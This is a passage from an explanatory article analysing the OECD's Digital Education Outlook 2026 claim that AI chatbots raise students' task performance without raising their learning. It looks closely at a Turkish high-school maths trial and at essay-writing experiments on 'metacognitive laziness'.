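# The OECD's January 2026 warning that AI chatbots raise students' task performance but not their learning

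## What the OECD published and what it claimed

On 19 January 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published *Digital Education Outlook 2026*, a 245-page review of research on generative AI in education. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other content on request. Most people know it through general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The OECD (2026) warned that these chatbots can improve the work students hand in without improving what the students know. It also argued that generative AI can help students learn when a teacher or designer gives it a clear teaching purpose.

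The OECD is a Paris-based organisation of mostly high-income countries. It collects comparable statistics, publishes research and gives governments non-binding advice. Its best-known work in education is PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. It also runs TALIS, a survey of teachers and school leaders.

### Who wrote it, and from what

The *Outlook* is a series on educational technology. *Using Generative AI in Education*, a set of conference slides (Vincent-Lancrin, 2026), lists the questions behind each edition. The 2021 edition covered the frontiers of AI and other technologies, and the 2023 edition compared countries' digital infrastructure and rules. The 2026 edition covers only generative AI: its effects on learning, its use by teachers, and its place in administration and research.

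Stéphan Vincent-Lancrin, deputy head of the OECD's Centre for Educational Research and Innovation, edited the 2026 edition and wrote its overview with Quentin Vidal, an OECD analyst. Invited specialists wrote or co-wrote eight other chapters, and the remaining four are interviews that Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal conducted with researchers. Korea and England helped pay for the project. The volume carries the usual notice that its opinions are not necessarily the official views of member countries.

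Apart from its own teacher survey, the OECD's book relies on other people's studies, so its warning is only as strong as those studies. In the overview, Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal concede that most current results come from very short interventions and that studies of educational tools often have too few participants. Some contributors also review their own research. Dragan Gašević, who wrote the chapter on skill development with Lixiang Yan, co-authored two of the essay-writing experiments that the overview draws on. This is normal in a small field, but it means the chapter is not a fully independent assessment.

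### The claim and its wording

In its online summary, the OECD says that general-purpose tools can raise students' performance on tasks, but "they do not necessarily lead to learning gains". In several studies, students with a chatbot produced better work than their classmates, but this advantage "disappears – and sometimes reverses – in exams when access is removed". Educational tools designed or used with a deliberate teaching purpose, by contrast, "tend to show sustained improvements in learning".

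The proposed explanation for the first half is cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool or another person instead of doing it yourself. In a plain-language article from the same month, the OECD said students miss out on "productive struggle", the effort through which they come to understand something. For example, a student who never has to find the next step in a proof can finish it without practice in finding steps.

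Both halves are hedged. "Not necessarily" allows that some students learn a good deal using an ordinary chatbot, and "tend to" allows that some educational tools fail. The OECD did not always hedge. Elsewhere in the online summary it wrote that outsourcing tasks without teaching guidance brings "no real learning gains", and in the plain-language article it wrote that exam performance gets worse, without the qualifier "sometimes". The cautious version fits the evidence better. In the Turkish maths trial that the OECD cites most prominently, even students whose chatbot was set up as a tutor scored no higher on the exam than those who studied as usual. Most of the literature consists of short experiments, which makes "sustained" a strong word.

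Press coverage stated the claim even more strongly. The German news agency dpa opened its story with a warning that AI may "lead to laziness and disinterest". The Sunday Guardian ran the story on 20 January as *Better results, less learning* (2026), and GovTech ran it as *OECD: Students Produce Better Work With AI, but Learn Less*, a headline that presented a possibility as a result. The agency included the second half of the claim several paragraphs down and ended with two paragraphs on an unrelated American study of AI and web search, which a hurried reader could easily attribute to the OECD.

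The word "laziness" comes from "metacognitive laziness", researchers' term for skipping the planning, monitoring and evaluating of one's own thinking when a chatbot is available. The term describes what a student does, not the student's character. Education Today's *GenAI Does Not Automatically Lead to Learning* (2026) blurred that distinction by calling it "intellectual laziness". The OECD presented laziness and disengagement as risks that "may deter skill acquisition in the long run", but the experiments directly measured the gap between students' performance on assisted work and on unassisted tests.

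Not every outlet took this line. *Warning over uncritical AI use in education*, from Ireland's public broadcaster RTÉ, led with the danger to critical thinking and judgement and did not mention laziness. It said in its second paragraph that AI can benefit students and teachers when they use it correctly. The European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, in *OECD Digital Education Outlook 2026*, said the core message was that how people design and use generative AI matters more than whether they use it.

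The OECD's warning came within a week of similar news. On 14 January, Michigan Public's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026) covered a study by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, although Penuel (2026), in *NEPC Review*, judged that the study "does not systematically weigh evidence". Eight months later, a review for the European Commission reached much the same two-part conclusion as the OECD, according to the Commission's *New reports examine how AI and digital technologies are shaping education* (2026). Like the OECD's report, it draws on existing research, so it adds a second interpretation of the evidence but no new trial.

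### Performance, learning and how to measure them

Task performance is the quality of the work a student produces while help is available. Learning is a gain in knowledge or skill that the student still shows when the help is gone. The two can differ widely.

Suppose Lena and Omar both score 50 out of 100 on a maths test. Over the next month, Lena does her homework with a chatbot and averages 90, while Omar works alone and averages 65. They then take a second test of the same difficulty, without help, and Lena scores 52 while Omar scores 62. Lena's task performance on the homework is 25 marks higher than Omar's, but she learns less, because her test score rises by 2 marks and his by 12.

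In the OECD's terms, Lena's advantage has reversed. If she had scored 62, it would only have disappeared, and if she had scored 70, the chatbot might have helped her learn as well as finish her homework. Her teacher, who saw only homework until the end of the month, would have ranked the two students in the wrong order. The second test also doesn't measure what either student will remember by the summer.

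Two students prove nothing about chatbots. Lena may have used one because she was already struggling. Comparing ten thousand users with ten thousand non-users would have the same weakness, because students who choose to use a chatbot may differ from the rest in ability, motivation or family income. A randomised controlled trial removes that choice by assigning students to conditions at random. With enough students, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If their later scores differ by more than chance would explain, the researchers can attribute the difference to the conditions. The result still applies only to those students, that tool and that length of time.

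Trials use different tests, so researchers often convert their results into effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average:

effect size = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

If one group averages 66 and the other 60, and the standard deviation is 15, the effect size is 6 ÷ 15 = 0.4. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the first group would do better than about 66% of the second. If the scores were less spread out, with a standard deviation of 10, the same six-mark gap would be an effect size of 0.6. The labels for effect sizes vary. The OECD's overview calls an effect below 0.2 small and one between 0.2 and 0.6 medium. Many researchers follow the psychologist Jacob Cohen, whose benchmarks are 0.2 for small,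 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for large. An effect of 0.63 is therefore large on the OECD's scale but closer to medium on Cohen's.

The OECD mixes percentages and percentage points in its book. For one study of AI help for tutors, it reports a gain in pass rates of 9 percentage points in the editorial and 9% in the overview. If a pass rate starts at 60%, a rise of 9 percentage points takes it to 69%, which is a 15% increase, while a rise of 9% takes it to only 65.4%. In the Turkish trial, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse in the exam, which means 17% below the comparison group's average. If the comparison group had averaged 60 marks, the chatbot group would have averaged about 50.

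### Chatbots and educational tools

The second half of the claim depends on what counts as an educational AI tool. The OECD uses that term for a generative AI system designed, trained or instructed to support learning or teaching. Developers can fine-tune a model, which means partly retraining it on relevant material, such as observations of how good teachers give feedback. Or they can configure it by writing standing instructions on how it should respond, such as to ask a question first, offer a hint and hold back the full solution.

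The OECD's examples include Khanmigo, a tutor from the American non-profit Khan Academy, and Socratic Playground, a research system that leads students through a problem by questioning them. Some tools serve teachers. JeepyTA, an assistant for university courses, drafts answers to students' questions, and the instructor can check them before they are sent.

An educational tool and a general-purpose chatbot may well run on the same model. Both chatbots in the Turkish trial used OpenAI's GPT-4, but the tutoring version had different instructions. The label "educational" therefore describes a tool's purpose and set-up, and is very weak evidence of its quality. The OECD's list of educational tutors includes Gauth, an app best known for solving homework problems that students photograph. Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal suspect that some "self-declared" educational tools underperform.

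Teachers can also use an ordinary chatbot for teaching. They can choose the task, show the class how to write requests and decide when to turn the screens off. The OECD counts this as use with a teaching purpose and finds that it can work. But one of its main examples is a British experiment in which people wrote very short stories after receiving ideas from a chatbot. Readers rated those stories as more creative and better written. The participants did not then write another story without the ideas, so by the OECD's definitions the experiment measured performance but not learning.

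Intelligent tutoring systems, which set exercises and adjust them to a student's mistakes, existed long before ChatGPT, and the OECD describes adaptive systems of this kind as effective overall. It says researchers have barely begun to study whether a generative tutor teaches better than a good older system.

### How many students were already using chatbots

By 2025, a great many students were using these tools. Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal found no authoritative international data on student use, so the OECD's overview relies on separate surveys. The table lists the main ones alongside a Eurostat figure that the European Commission cites.

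| Place and year | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 2024 | Representative sample aged 8 to 18 | Generative AI at least once a week | About 8% in primary school, 30% in lower secondary, half in general upper secondary, 40% in vocational education |
| Estonia, 2024 | About 16,000 students in grades 6 to 12 | AI tools to support their studies | 74% in lower secondary, 90% in upper secondary |
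| Seven European countries, 2024 | More than 7,000 people aged 12 to 17 | Ever having used ChatGPT | 48% |
| Germany, with six Austrian institutions, 2025 | About 23,000 students in higher education | Any use of AI; daily or weekly use | 94%; 65% |
| European Union, 2025 | People aged 16 to 24 | Generative AI for formal education | About 40% |

The Swiss survey shows most clearly how use differs by age, because every age group answered the same question. Use at home rose just as steeply with age, from roughly 9% of primary pupils to 33% in lower secondary and 54% in general upper secondary.

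Comparisons between rows are much less reliable because the figures measure different things. The figure for lower secondary pupils in Estonia is more than twice the Swiss one, but it covers AI tools of any kind with no minimum frequency, while the Swiss figure counts only weekly use of generative AI. Including less frequent use raised the Swiss figure for general upper secondary students from about half to about 70%.

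Surveys within one country give different results for similar reasons. *Student engagement with AI tools in learning* (Granström and Oppi, 2025), the source of the Estonian figures, also describes a smaller survey of grades 3 to 9, in which 66% had used generative AI in the past month. In Switzerland, a separate 2024 study found that a third of young people used AI tools every week, according to Swissinfo's *Young Swiss are using AI more and more*. That figure is not broken down by type of school.

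The samples also differ. The Eurostat figure covers people aged 16 to 24, many of whom have left education, which helps explain why it is lower than the German one. The German survey reached only students in their third semester or later, in a handful of subjects that included engineering and psychology.

Trends are even harder to determine. For the United States, the OECD cites three figures for AI use among secondary students: 25 to 33% in 2023, close to 50% in 2024 and 68% in 2025. The 2023 figure is for use in schoolwork, while the 2025 figure is for any use of chatbots and covers only 15- to 17-year-olds. Use almost certainly grew, but these figures don't show by how much. The French figures are slightly easier to compare, with 55% of higher education students using generative AI in a 2023 survey and 82% in 2025, though different organisations ran the two surveys.

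How students use the tools bears more directly on the OECD's argument. The seven-country survey asked young people how they used AI when studying outside school without a teacher's instructions, and let them choose several answers. The most common use was finding information, at 56%, followed by getting explanations of terms and concepts, at 45%. Thirty-one percent asked for complete solutions to tasks, and 20% used AI to plan their learning or track their progress. In the smaller Estonian survey that Granström and Oppi describe, 62% of users wanted to save time and about a quarter wanted the AI to complete tasks for them. Among the German university students, about a third used AI as a learning partner, for instance to talk through course content.

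These answers make it plausible that offloading is widespread, but they also show that many students ask for explanations. They don't show how much anyone learned, because a student who asks for a complete solution may copy it or use it to check their own attempt, and would tick the same box either way.

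## A maths experiment in Turkish high schools

The trial behind the OECD's 17% figure took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey. Researchers from the University of Pennsylvania ran it with a teacher who had chaired the school's maths department. In a July 2024 working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues reported that an ordinary chatbot raised students' scores during practice but lowered them in the exam that followed. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, with the same headline figures.

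### How the trial worked

Nearly 1,000 students took part, in about fifty classes from grades 9 to 11. Each class had four 90-minute sessions (six in the OECD's overview), which together covered about 15% of the semester's maths curriculum. A session began with the teacher reviewing a topic the class had already studied, such as combinations or the equation of a line, and solving examples on the board. Students then practised on four or five problems, and only this part differed between the groups. Finally, they took an exam of four problems without books, notes or laptops.

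Teachers wrote each exam problem to test the same idea as one of the practice problems. In one 11th-grade session, students practised finding the line that passes through (−2, 3) and runs parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The exam then asked for the line through (1, −2) perpendicular to −x + 2y = 4. Working out how slopes behave in the first problem gave a student a good start on the second, but only copying down the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, did not.

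The school places students in its ordinary classes at random. The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions for all four sessions, using an algorithm that balanced the groups and worked around the timetable, since they had only 52 laptops. They excluded from their main analysis honours classes, which the school does not fill at random, and students who skipped the background survey. Of the remaining 839 students, 320 practised with notes and a textbook, 242 with a chatbot called GPT Base and 277 with one called GPT Tutor. The three groups had nearly identical grades from the previous year and missed class about equally often.

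In five sessions, the laptops arrived late, the software failed or the teacher forgot that the class was supposed to use a chatbot. The researchers still counted those classes in their assigned groups to keep the random comparison intact, and the results barely changed when they dropped the faulty sessions.

Independent graders, all postgraduate students in engineering or mathematics, marked the papers blind. Both the practice work and the exam counted towards students' final grades, which gave students a reason to take the exam seriously but also to get the practice answers right by any means available. The arrangement is realistic, since graded homework creates the same temptation. Practice that earned no marks might have produced less copying.

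### Two chatbots, one model

Students in the comparison group worked on paper with their notes and textbook. The other two groups could use the same materials and also had a laptop that could access only the chatbot.

GPT Base looked and behaved much like ChatGPT. Its standing instructions contained the current problem and directions for GPT-4 to tutor the student through it and "follow the student's instructions carefully." The OECD treats GPT Base as a general-purpose chatbot, which is fair despite the tutoring instruction, because GPT-4 typically supplied a full solution when a student asked for the answer.

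GPT Tutor had much longer instructions, which differed from problem to problem. GPT-4 had to ask what the student had tried and where they were stuck before giving any help. It then had to offer as little information as possible, adding more only if the student still struggled. It could never give the full solution, even if the student tried to override the rules. If a student typed a correct answer, GPT-4 could confirm it but had to ask for an explanation.

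The instructions also included the correct solution, common student mistakes and a response to each, all written by teachers. For the parallel-line problem, the teachers set out four steps: find the slope of the original line (2/3), recall that parallel lines share a slope, write the equation through the given point, and simplify. If a student had not started, GPT-4 was to ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If a student took the slope to be 2, it was to warn them that the equation was not yet in a form that shows the slope directly.

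Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor withheld answers and was given the correct solution, so the trial cannot show which difference mattered more. The trial tested only one fairly basic design. According to the OECD's overview, there is no indication that GPT Tutor adapted to individual students as some older tutoring systems do.

### How large the gains and the loss were

The researchers compared the groups with a regression, a calculation that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. In simplified form, it was:

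score = a × (GPT Base) + b × (GPT Tutor) + c × (previous year's grades) + adjustments for session, grader, grade level and teacher + unexplained variation

"GPT Base" equals 1 for a student in that group and 0 for everyone else, and "GPT Tutor" works the same way. The number *a* is the difference in score between a GPT Base student and a similar student who practised with a textbook. The table below adds these estimated differences to the textbook group's average and converts the results to marks out of 100. The effect sizes use the textbook group's standard deviation.

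| Condition | Practice average | Exam average | Effect size, practice | Effect size, exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 | – | – |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 | 0.48 | −0.19 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 | 1.26 | −0.01 |

During practice, GPT Base students scored 48% higher than the textbook group and GPT Tutor students scored 127% higher. These percentages are large partly because the textbook group averaged only 28 marks on the problems, which were hard and included some from university entrance exams.

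The 17% loss in the exam amounts to 5.4 marks, or about a fifth of one problem on a four-problem paper. The effect size of 0.19 is small on both the OECD's scale and Cohen's. Such a loss from a few short practice periods would still concern a teacher, especially if it built up over a year, but nobody measured whether it did.

The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) running from a loss of about 1 mark to about 10. For GPT Tutor, the interval runs from about 3 marks below the textbook group to 2 above. The trial gives good evidence that GPT Tutor had no large effect on exam scores in either direction, a disappointing result for a tool that more than doubled practice scores.

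The size of the GPT Base loss also depends on the method. Before the trial, the researchers registered a plan to compare the groups' plain averages, which gives a gap of 3.5 marks, or 11%. The published 17% comes from the regression, and other versions of it give losses of between 4.1 and 6.9 marks. In every version, GPT Base students did worse by more than chance would readily explain, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than the 17% figure.

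GPT Base also narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger students during practice. It raised the scores of students with below-median grades by about 18 marks and those of stronger students by about 10. The usual spread of scores returned in the exam.

Only the GPT Base group fell behind, but the OECD's editorial does not make this clear. Mathias Cormann, the organisation's secretary-general, cites the practice gains for both chatbots and then writes that "students performed 17% worse once access was removed", without specifying which students. Anyone who read only the editorial would assume that both groups fell behind. That reading also weakens Cormann's conclusion that generative AI can undermine learning unless it is designed to support it, because GPT Tutor was designed to support learning. The OECD's overview, later in the same book, separates the groups correctly. FutureEd, an American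 education think tank, did not separate them in 2026 when it summarised the trial as showing that students who used AI to study maths learned less than those who did not.

### What students typed and what they thought they had learned

GPT Base students may have done worse in the exam because they learned wrong methods from GPT-4, or because they let it do the work and missed the practice. The researchers favour the second explanation and describe GPT Base as a "crutch". The OECD's term for this kind of reliance is cognitive offloading.

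In the chat logs from the first session, 38% of students' opening messages to GPT Base just repeated the text of the problem, 29% asked for the answer, and 8% asked for help. By the fourth session, 36% asked for the answer and 9% asked for help.

GPT Tutor students started similarly, with 31% of opening messages repeating the problem, but many changed their approach over time, evidently once asking for the answer had stopped working. By the fourth session, the most common opening message was the student's own attempt at an answer (24%), followed by a request for help (22%). GPT Tutor students also sent more messages per problem than GPT Base students and spent about two minutes longer with the chatbot in each session, compared with an average of 15.5 minutes for GPT Base.

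GPT-4 made mistakes often enough that the first explanation is also plausible. The researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It answered correctly 51% of the time, used faulty reasoning 42% of the time, and reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic error 8% of the time.

If GPT-4's faulty reasoning had misled students, they should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the practice problems it tended to get wrong. Bastani and colleagues found that faulty reasoning sharply reduced GPT Base students' practice scores but had no statistically detectable effect on their answers to the matching exam problems. Arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much, although high school students should find them easier to spot. Both patterns suggest that students copied answers without following the working.

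The evidence doesn't prove that a chatbot that made no mistakes would have harmed these students. GPT-4's arithmetic errors may have carried over into the exam, though that result is only weakly significant. More importantly, in the same analysis, GPT Base students still scored an estimated 3.5 marks lower in the exam on problems that GPT-4 always answered correctly, but the margin of error is wide enough to include no loss at all. If the estimate is accurate, about two-thirds of the loss came from something other than GPT-4's mistakes, and offloading is the obvious candidate.

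The researchers randomised which chatbot students received but had no control over how each student used it. Students who asked for answers may have been less interested in maths to begin with. The logs show what typically happened in each group, but not how much a particular student lost by copying.

Students misjudged the effect. In a short survey after each exam, GPT Base students did not report learning less or performing worse than the textbook group did, even though they scored lower. GPT Tutor students rated their exam performance higher than the textbook group rated its own, although the two groups scored about the same. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, an account from the researchers' business school, adds that even high-achieving students were too optimistic.

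The survey also asked how many minutes of exam time students would give up to have the chatbot's help. Compared with the textbook group, GPT Base students offered about two minutes more and GPT Tutor students nearly four minutes more. This was reasonable for students who wanted higher marks, since the chatbots did raise marks while they were available. But it makes students' enthusiasm for a tool weak evidence of whether they are learning from it.

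### One school, four sessions and a model from 2023

The exam came straight after practice, so the trial measured what students could do a few minutes later. No one tested them again after a week or at the end of the year. The loss might have faded once everyone had revised for the next big exam, or grown as new topics built on the old ones. Longer trials, covered later, are better suited to testing this.

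The students were also an unusual group. More than three-quarters had two parents with college degrees, and 62% had a private tutor. Many could make up for a wasted practice session with paid help. Students without that option might lose more from an ordinary chatbot, or gain more from a good one because they have fewer other sources of help. There is little evidence from the trial on either possibility, although exam results for students with and without private tutors did not differ clearly.

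Laptops alone are unlikely to explain the loss. The comparison group had none, so screens may have distracted the other students, but GPT Tutor students used the same laptops and did as well in the exam as those who worked on paper.

Dolan (2026) points out in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch* that chatbots were still a novelty in 2023. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that he had not expected AI to harm learning, and that the team had tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering". Sungu wants more research on long-term effects. Dolan says it would be a misreading to conclude that well-designed AI cannot improve learning. A more elaborate tutor in an American physics course, discussed below, did produce gains.

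The model's age matters mainly because it affects accuracy. GPT-4 got about half of these problems wrong, while a leading model in late 2026 would rarely fail on ordinary high school maths. On problems that GPT-4 always answered correctly, GPT Base raised practice scores by about 36 marks, compared with 14 overall. A newer chatbot with the same instructions could therefore raise practice scores far more than GPT Base did. The exam loss might shrink, since students would rarely be copying wrong answers, and the data can't rule out that it would vanish. Even if it did, the gap between task performance and learning would be wider than in 2023, because students would gain about 36 marks in practice and nothing in the exam.

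Greater accuracy also makes one of GPT Tutor's safeguards less important, because a newer model seldom needs a teacher to supply the solution. It doesn't replace the other safeguard, the instruction not to give away answers. A better model that answers every request still lets students skip the same steps, and they still have the same reasons to ask, such as a deadline or a grade. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 analysis that pools results from many studies, found that the model version made no significant difference to learning. However, it compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

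### Replications and criticism

No published study appears to have repeated the trial with the same chatbots in another school. A repeat would be fairly easy, because the working paper includes sample instructions and the practice and exam problems.

The closest evidence comes from experiments with other designs. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that people who had received help from AI gave up sooner and did worse once they had to work alone. This supports the GPT Base result and suggests a reason for it. Instant help may make people less willing to keep working on a hard problem, which would show in an exam taken minutes later.

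An earlier experiment found that help from ChatGPT improved learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) describes a test with 274 participants across four areas of maths. Those who received hints written by ChatGPT showed a learning gain of 17%, compared with less than 2% for those who had no help. Two differences between the experiments help reconcile this with the Turkish result. The hints were prepared in advance, whereas GPT Base students could ask for a solution whenever they liked. The Turkish students without a chatbot also had their notes, their textbook and a recent lesson to draw on, which is a much harder standard to beat than no help at all.

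In a June 2026 working paper, Rismanchian and colleagues looked for similar effects outside an experiment. According to FutureEd, they found that students' scores on supervised word problems fell after ChatGPT appeared, but their scores on graphing problems did not. A chatbot can solve a word problem that a student pastes in, so the pattern fits the offloading explanation. But the researchers could not observe which students had used AI, and other changes over the same years may have contributed.

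Critics of the Turkish trial have focused more on what it means than on its methods. *AI in Education Research* (2024), a blog post written soon after the working paper appeared, called the study well designed but questioned its premise and conclusions. One premise open to dispute is that students should be able to do these problems alone. If they will always have a chatbot, an exam without one could seem artificial.

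Bastani and colleagues anticipate this objection by comparing chatbots with calculators, which reduced the need for mental arithmetic without ruining mathematics. They argue that generative AI is different because it covers a much broader range of intellectual skills, and because it is unreliable, so people need those skills to check its work. Unreliability was a strong argument when GPT-4 got half the answers wrong, but it is now much weaker for high school maths. Newer models can also take over more of what a student is supposed to practise, which strengthens the argument from breadth. Whatever the technology can do, students also need basic skills to learn more advanced ones. Schools teach the slope of a line partly because students need it to understand calculus, and someone who has never grasped it will struggle to follow even an accurate chatbot explanation of a derivative.

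## Essay-writing experiments and "metacognitive laziness"

In the Turkish trial, the researchers inferred from marks and chat logs that students had let a chatbot do their thinking. In three essay-writing experiments that the OECD cites, researchers observed people more closely as they worked, tracking which pages they opened, how they asked for help and how active their brains were. The phrase "metacognitive laziness" comes from one of these experiments, in which students who revised an essay with ChatGPT learned about as much as students who revised it alone.

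### Cognitive offloading before chatbots

Psychologists studied cognitive offloading long before ChatGPT existed. Liu and colleagues give the examples of writing a note, typing a sum into a calculator and using a search engine, and the notes to the podcast Change, Technically add a grocery list. The list is more reliable than memory and leaves the shopper free to think about something else. The shopper may forget the items sooner, but this matters little because the goal is to buy them. Homework is different because the teacher usually doesn't need the answers and sets the task to make students think.

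Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) measured the trade-off in experiments where people copied patterns on a screen. When looking back at the original was easy, people relied on it, copied well and remembered little in a surprise test. When the researchers made looking back harder, people copied less well and remembered more. In another experiment, people who had to rely on the original as much as possible but knew that a memory test was coming avoided almost all of the loss. Memory therefore depends partly on whether people are trying to learn, even when the tool and the task stay the same.

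Effort during practice also helps memory. People remember a word better if they produced it themselves than if they only read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. Robert and Elizabeth Bjork use the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that slow learners down in practice but improve what they can recall later, such as testing themselves instead of rereading. The difficulty has to be manageable, though. Someone who has no idea how to begin a proof would gain more from a hint than from an hour with a blank page.

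Students can also offload metacognition, by asking a chatbot what to do next or whether a paragraph is good enough. Some researchers argue that this is worse than offloading a calculation, because a feeling of difficulty prompts people to slow down and think, and a fluent answer removes that feeling. The evidence usually cited for this, a 2007 study by Alter and colleagues, is weak. In its best-known experiment, hard-to-read type seemed to make people reason more carefully, but Meyer and colleagues (2015) pooled many attempts to repeat the experiment and found no effect.

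### Revising an essay with four kinds of help

Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, compared students who received different kinds of help with the same essay. The *British Journal of Educational Technology* published the study in 2025. The researchers, mostly at Peking University or Monash University in Melbourne, ran the experiment between July and September 2023 with 117 university students in China who spoke English as a second language.

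All the students spent two hours reading about three topics and writing 200 to 400 words in English on education in 2035. The topics were AI, scaffolding (support that teachers gradually withdraw) and differentiated teaching (adapting lessons to different students). They then had an hour to revise. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four conditions, which differed only during that hour.

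The control group had only the basic tools that all students had throughout, including a planner, a timer and a dictionary. The ChatGPT group could also consult GPT-4, which had the readings, the marking criteria and the student's draft. GPT-4 had instructions to give advice but not write the essay. A third group could chat live with an experienced teacher of academic writing. The checklist group could request automated feedback on grammar, style, originality and content. Some of that feedback also came from GPT-4, so two of the four groups used generative AI.

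The researchers marked each essay out of 25 before and after revision. They also gave students a ten-question test on AI in education before and after the experiment.

| Group | Essay before revision | Essay after revision | Average gain in essay score | Average gain in knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.7 | 16.3 | 1.6 | 20 percentage points |
| ChatGPT | 13.5 | 17.1 | 3.6 | 19 percentage points |
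| Human expert | 14.9 | 16.4 | 1.5 | 14 percentage points |
| Checklist | 14.4 | 15.8 | 1.4 | 16 percentage points |

The checklist group's final essay score is calculated here by adding its average gain to its starting score, because the published table prints the starting score twice. The paper's text lists 30 students in the control group and 27 in the checklist group, but the table of essay scores reverses these numbers. The ChatGPT group had 35 students and the human expert group had 25.

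The ChatGPT group's essays improved by about two marks more than any other group's, a difference too large to put down to chance. But its finished essays averaged only 0.8 marks more than the control group's, an effect size of about 0.3, which could easily be chance with groups this small. More than half of the ChatGPT group's advantage in improvement came from its lower starting point. Groups that happen to start low tend to catch up somewhat whatever help they get, so the trial probably overstates ChatGPT's effect.

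Fan and colleagues were surprised that ChatGPT beat an experienced teacher. But the median student in the human expert group gained nothing, so one hour of typed conversation with a teacher was a weak benchmark. The researchers also saw some students paste ChatGPT's example sentences into their essays, and suspect that these students were meeting the marking criteria without becoming better writers.

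The ChatGPT and control groups improved almost equally on the knowledge test. All four groups also scored about the same on a second test, about AI in healthcare, which measured whether students could apply what they had learned to a new subject. These results support the OECD's cautious wording that better work does "not necessarily" bring learning gains, but they do not show a loss. Fan and colleagues treat the similar scores on the second test as support for the argument that students learn better when they regulate their own work, but if that were so, the ChatGPT group should have scored lower.

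The tests could have missed a difference in either direction. The groups were so small that a true gap of seven or eight percentage points between the ChatGPT and control groups could have gone undetected. More importantly, the questions were about AI, and everyone had read the materials for up to two hours before the groups were treated differently. One question was how to make an algorithm work better, and "By analyzing more data" was one of the options. An hour of help with an essay was unlikely to change anyone's answer. No one had to write a second essay unaided, so we can't know from this trial whether ChatGPT made anyone a better or worse writer.

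Students also rated their interest, effort, competence and stress. The groups did not differ significantly on any of these, and the control group reported the least interest. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) nevertheless cites what appears to be this experiment for the claims that "frequent use" of generative AI can foster metacognitive laziness and that offloading can stunt motivation. Students in the experiment used ChatGPT for one hour, and they did not report lower motivation than the other groups.

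### How clicks became evidence of laziness

For Fan and colleagues, metacognitive laziness also includes depending on AI and connecting planning and checking less effectively with the task. To look for it, they recorded page views, clicks, mouse movements and keystrokes, then used fixed rules to infer mental processes from them. Opening the instructions or marking criteria counted as orientation, drawing up a plan as planning, and looking at the timer as monitoring. Leaving the essay to reread the instructions and then returning to it could count as evaluation.

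During revision, the ChatGPT group planned and monitored about as often as the control group by these measures, and it opened the instructions and criteria more often. Only the checklist group evaluated significantly more than the control group did. The action counts therefore provide no evidence that students with ChatGPT regulated their work less than students with no help.

The rules also favoured the checklist. Opening it while writing automatically counted as evaluation, even if the student then ignored it, whereas any message to ChatGPT or the teacher counted as "other". For example, a student might ask ChatGPT whether the second paragraph meets the marking criteria, disagree with the reply and keep the paragraph. That student would have evaluated both the essay and the advice, but the only entry in the log would be "other".

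The case for laziness depends mostly on the order of students' actions. For each group, the researchers calculated how likely one process was to follow another:

probability of moving from A to B = times B came straight after A ÷ times anything came straight after A

The ChatGPT group often moved in a loop between the chatbot, revising and evaluation, while the control group more often moved between revising and the readings or instructions. But the probabilities of all the moves from one process must add up to 100%, so adding a new tool lowers the probability of moving to the others, even if students use them as much as before. If a student leaves the essay ten times, five times for the readings and five for the instructions, the probability of moving to the readings is 50%. If the student also visits a chatbot 15 times, the same five visits to the readings give a probability of 20%.

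Comparing ChatGPT with the human expert avoids this problem, because students in both groups had someone or something to ask. Students with the expert moved more often than those with ChatGPT between revising and the readings, and between the instructions and evaluation. This is the study's best evidence that students handled the chatbot differently from a person, but it is thin because the researchers highlighted any difference above 10% instead of testing whether it could be due to chance.

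Even if the difference is real, "laziness" is a harsh word for it. The researchers had reminded all the students to use the instructions and criteria to get a higher score. Asking a tool that already had the criteria and could reply within 30 seconds was a sensible way to do that. Fan and colleagues are more careful than many people who quote them, calling metacognitive laziness a potential effect and listing the lack of an established measure of it among the study's limitations.

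A 2024 experiment by Urban and colleagues, which Fan and colleagues cite, examined metacognition more directly by asking students to judge their own work. Students using ChatGPT found a creative problem easier and put in less effort. Those who found ChatGPT more useful also tended to judge their work less accurately. This resembles the overconfidence of the Turkish students who used GPT Tutor, and it is a more specific problem than laziness, because students who believe their work is finished have no reason to keep going.

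### Asking a teacher and asking ChatGPT

Researchers often divide asking for help into steps. A student notices a problem, works out what it is (for example, the second paragraph doesn't follow from the first), asks a question, evaluates the answer, and repeats the process if the problem remains. In *Unpacking help-seeking process through multimodal learning analytics*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2025), including Fan and Gašević, compared how students went through these steps with ChatGPT and with an experienced teacher. They asked a few dozen university students to write and revise an essay, recorded their clicks and eye movements, and transcribed their conversations.

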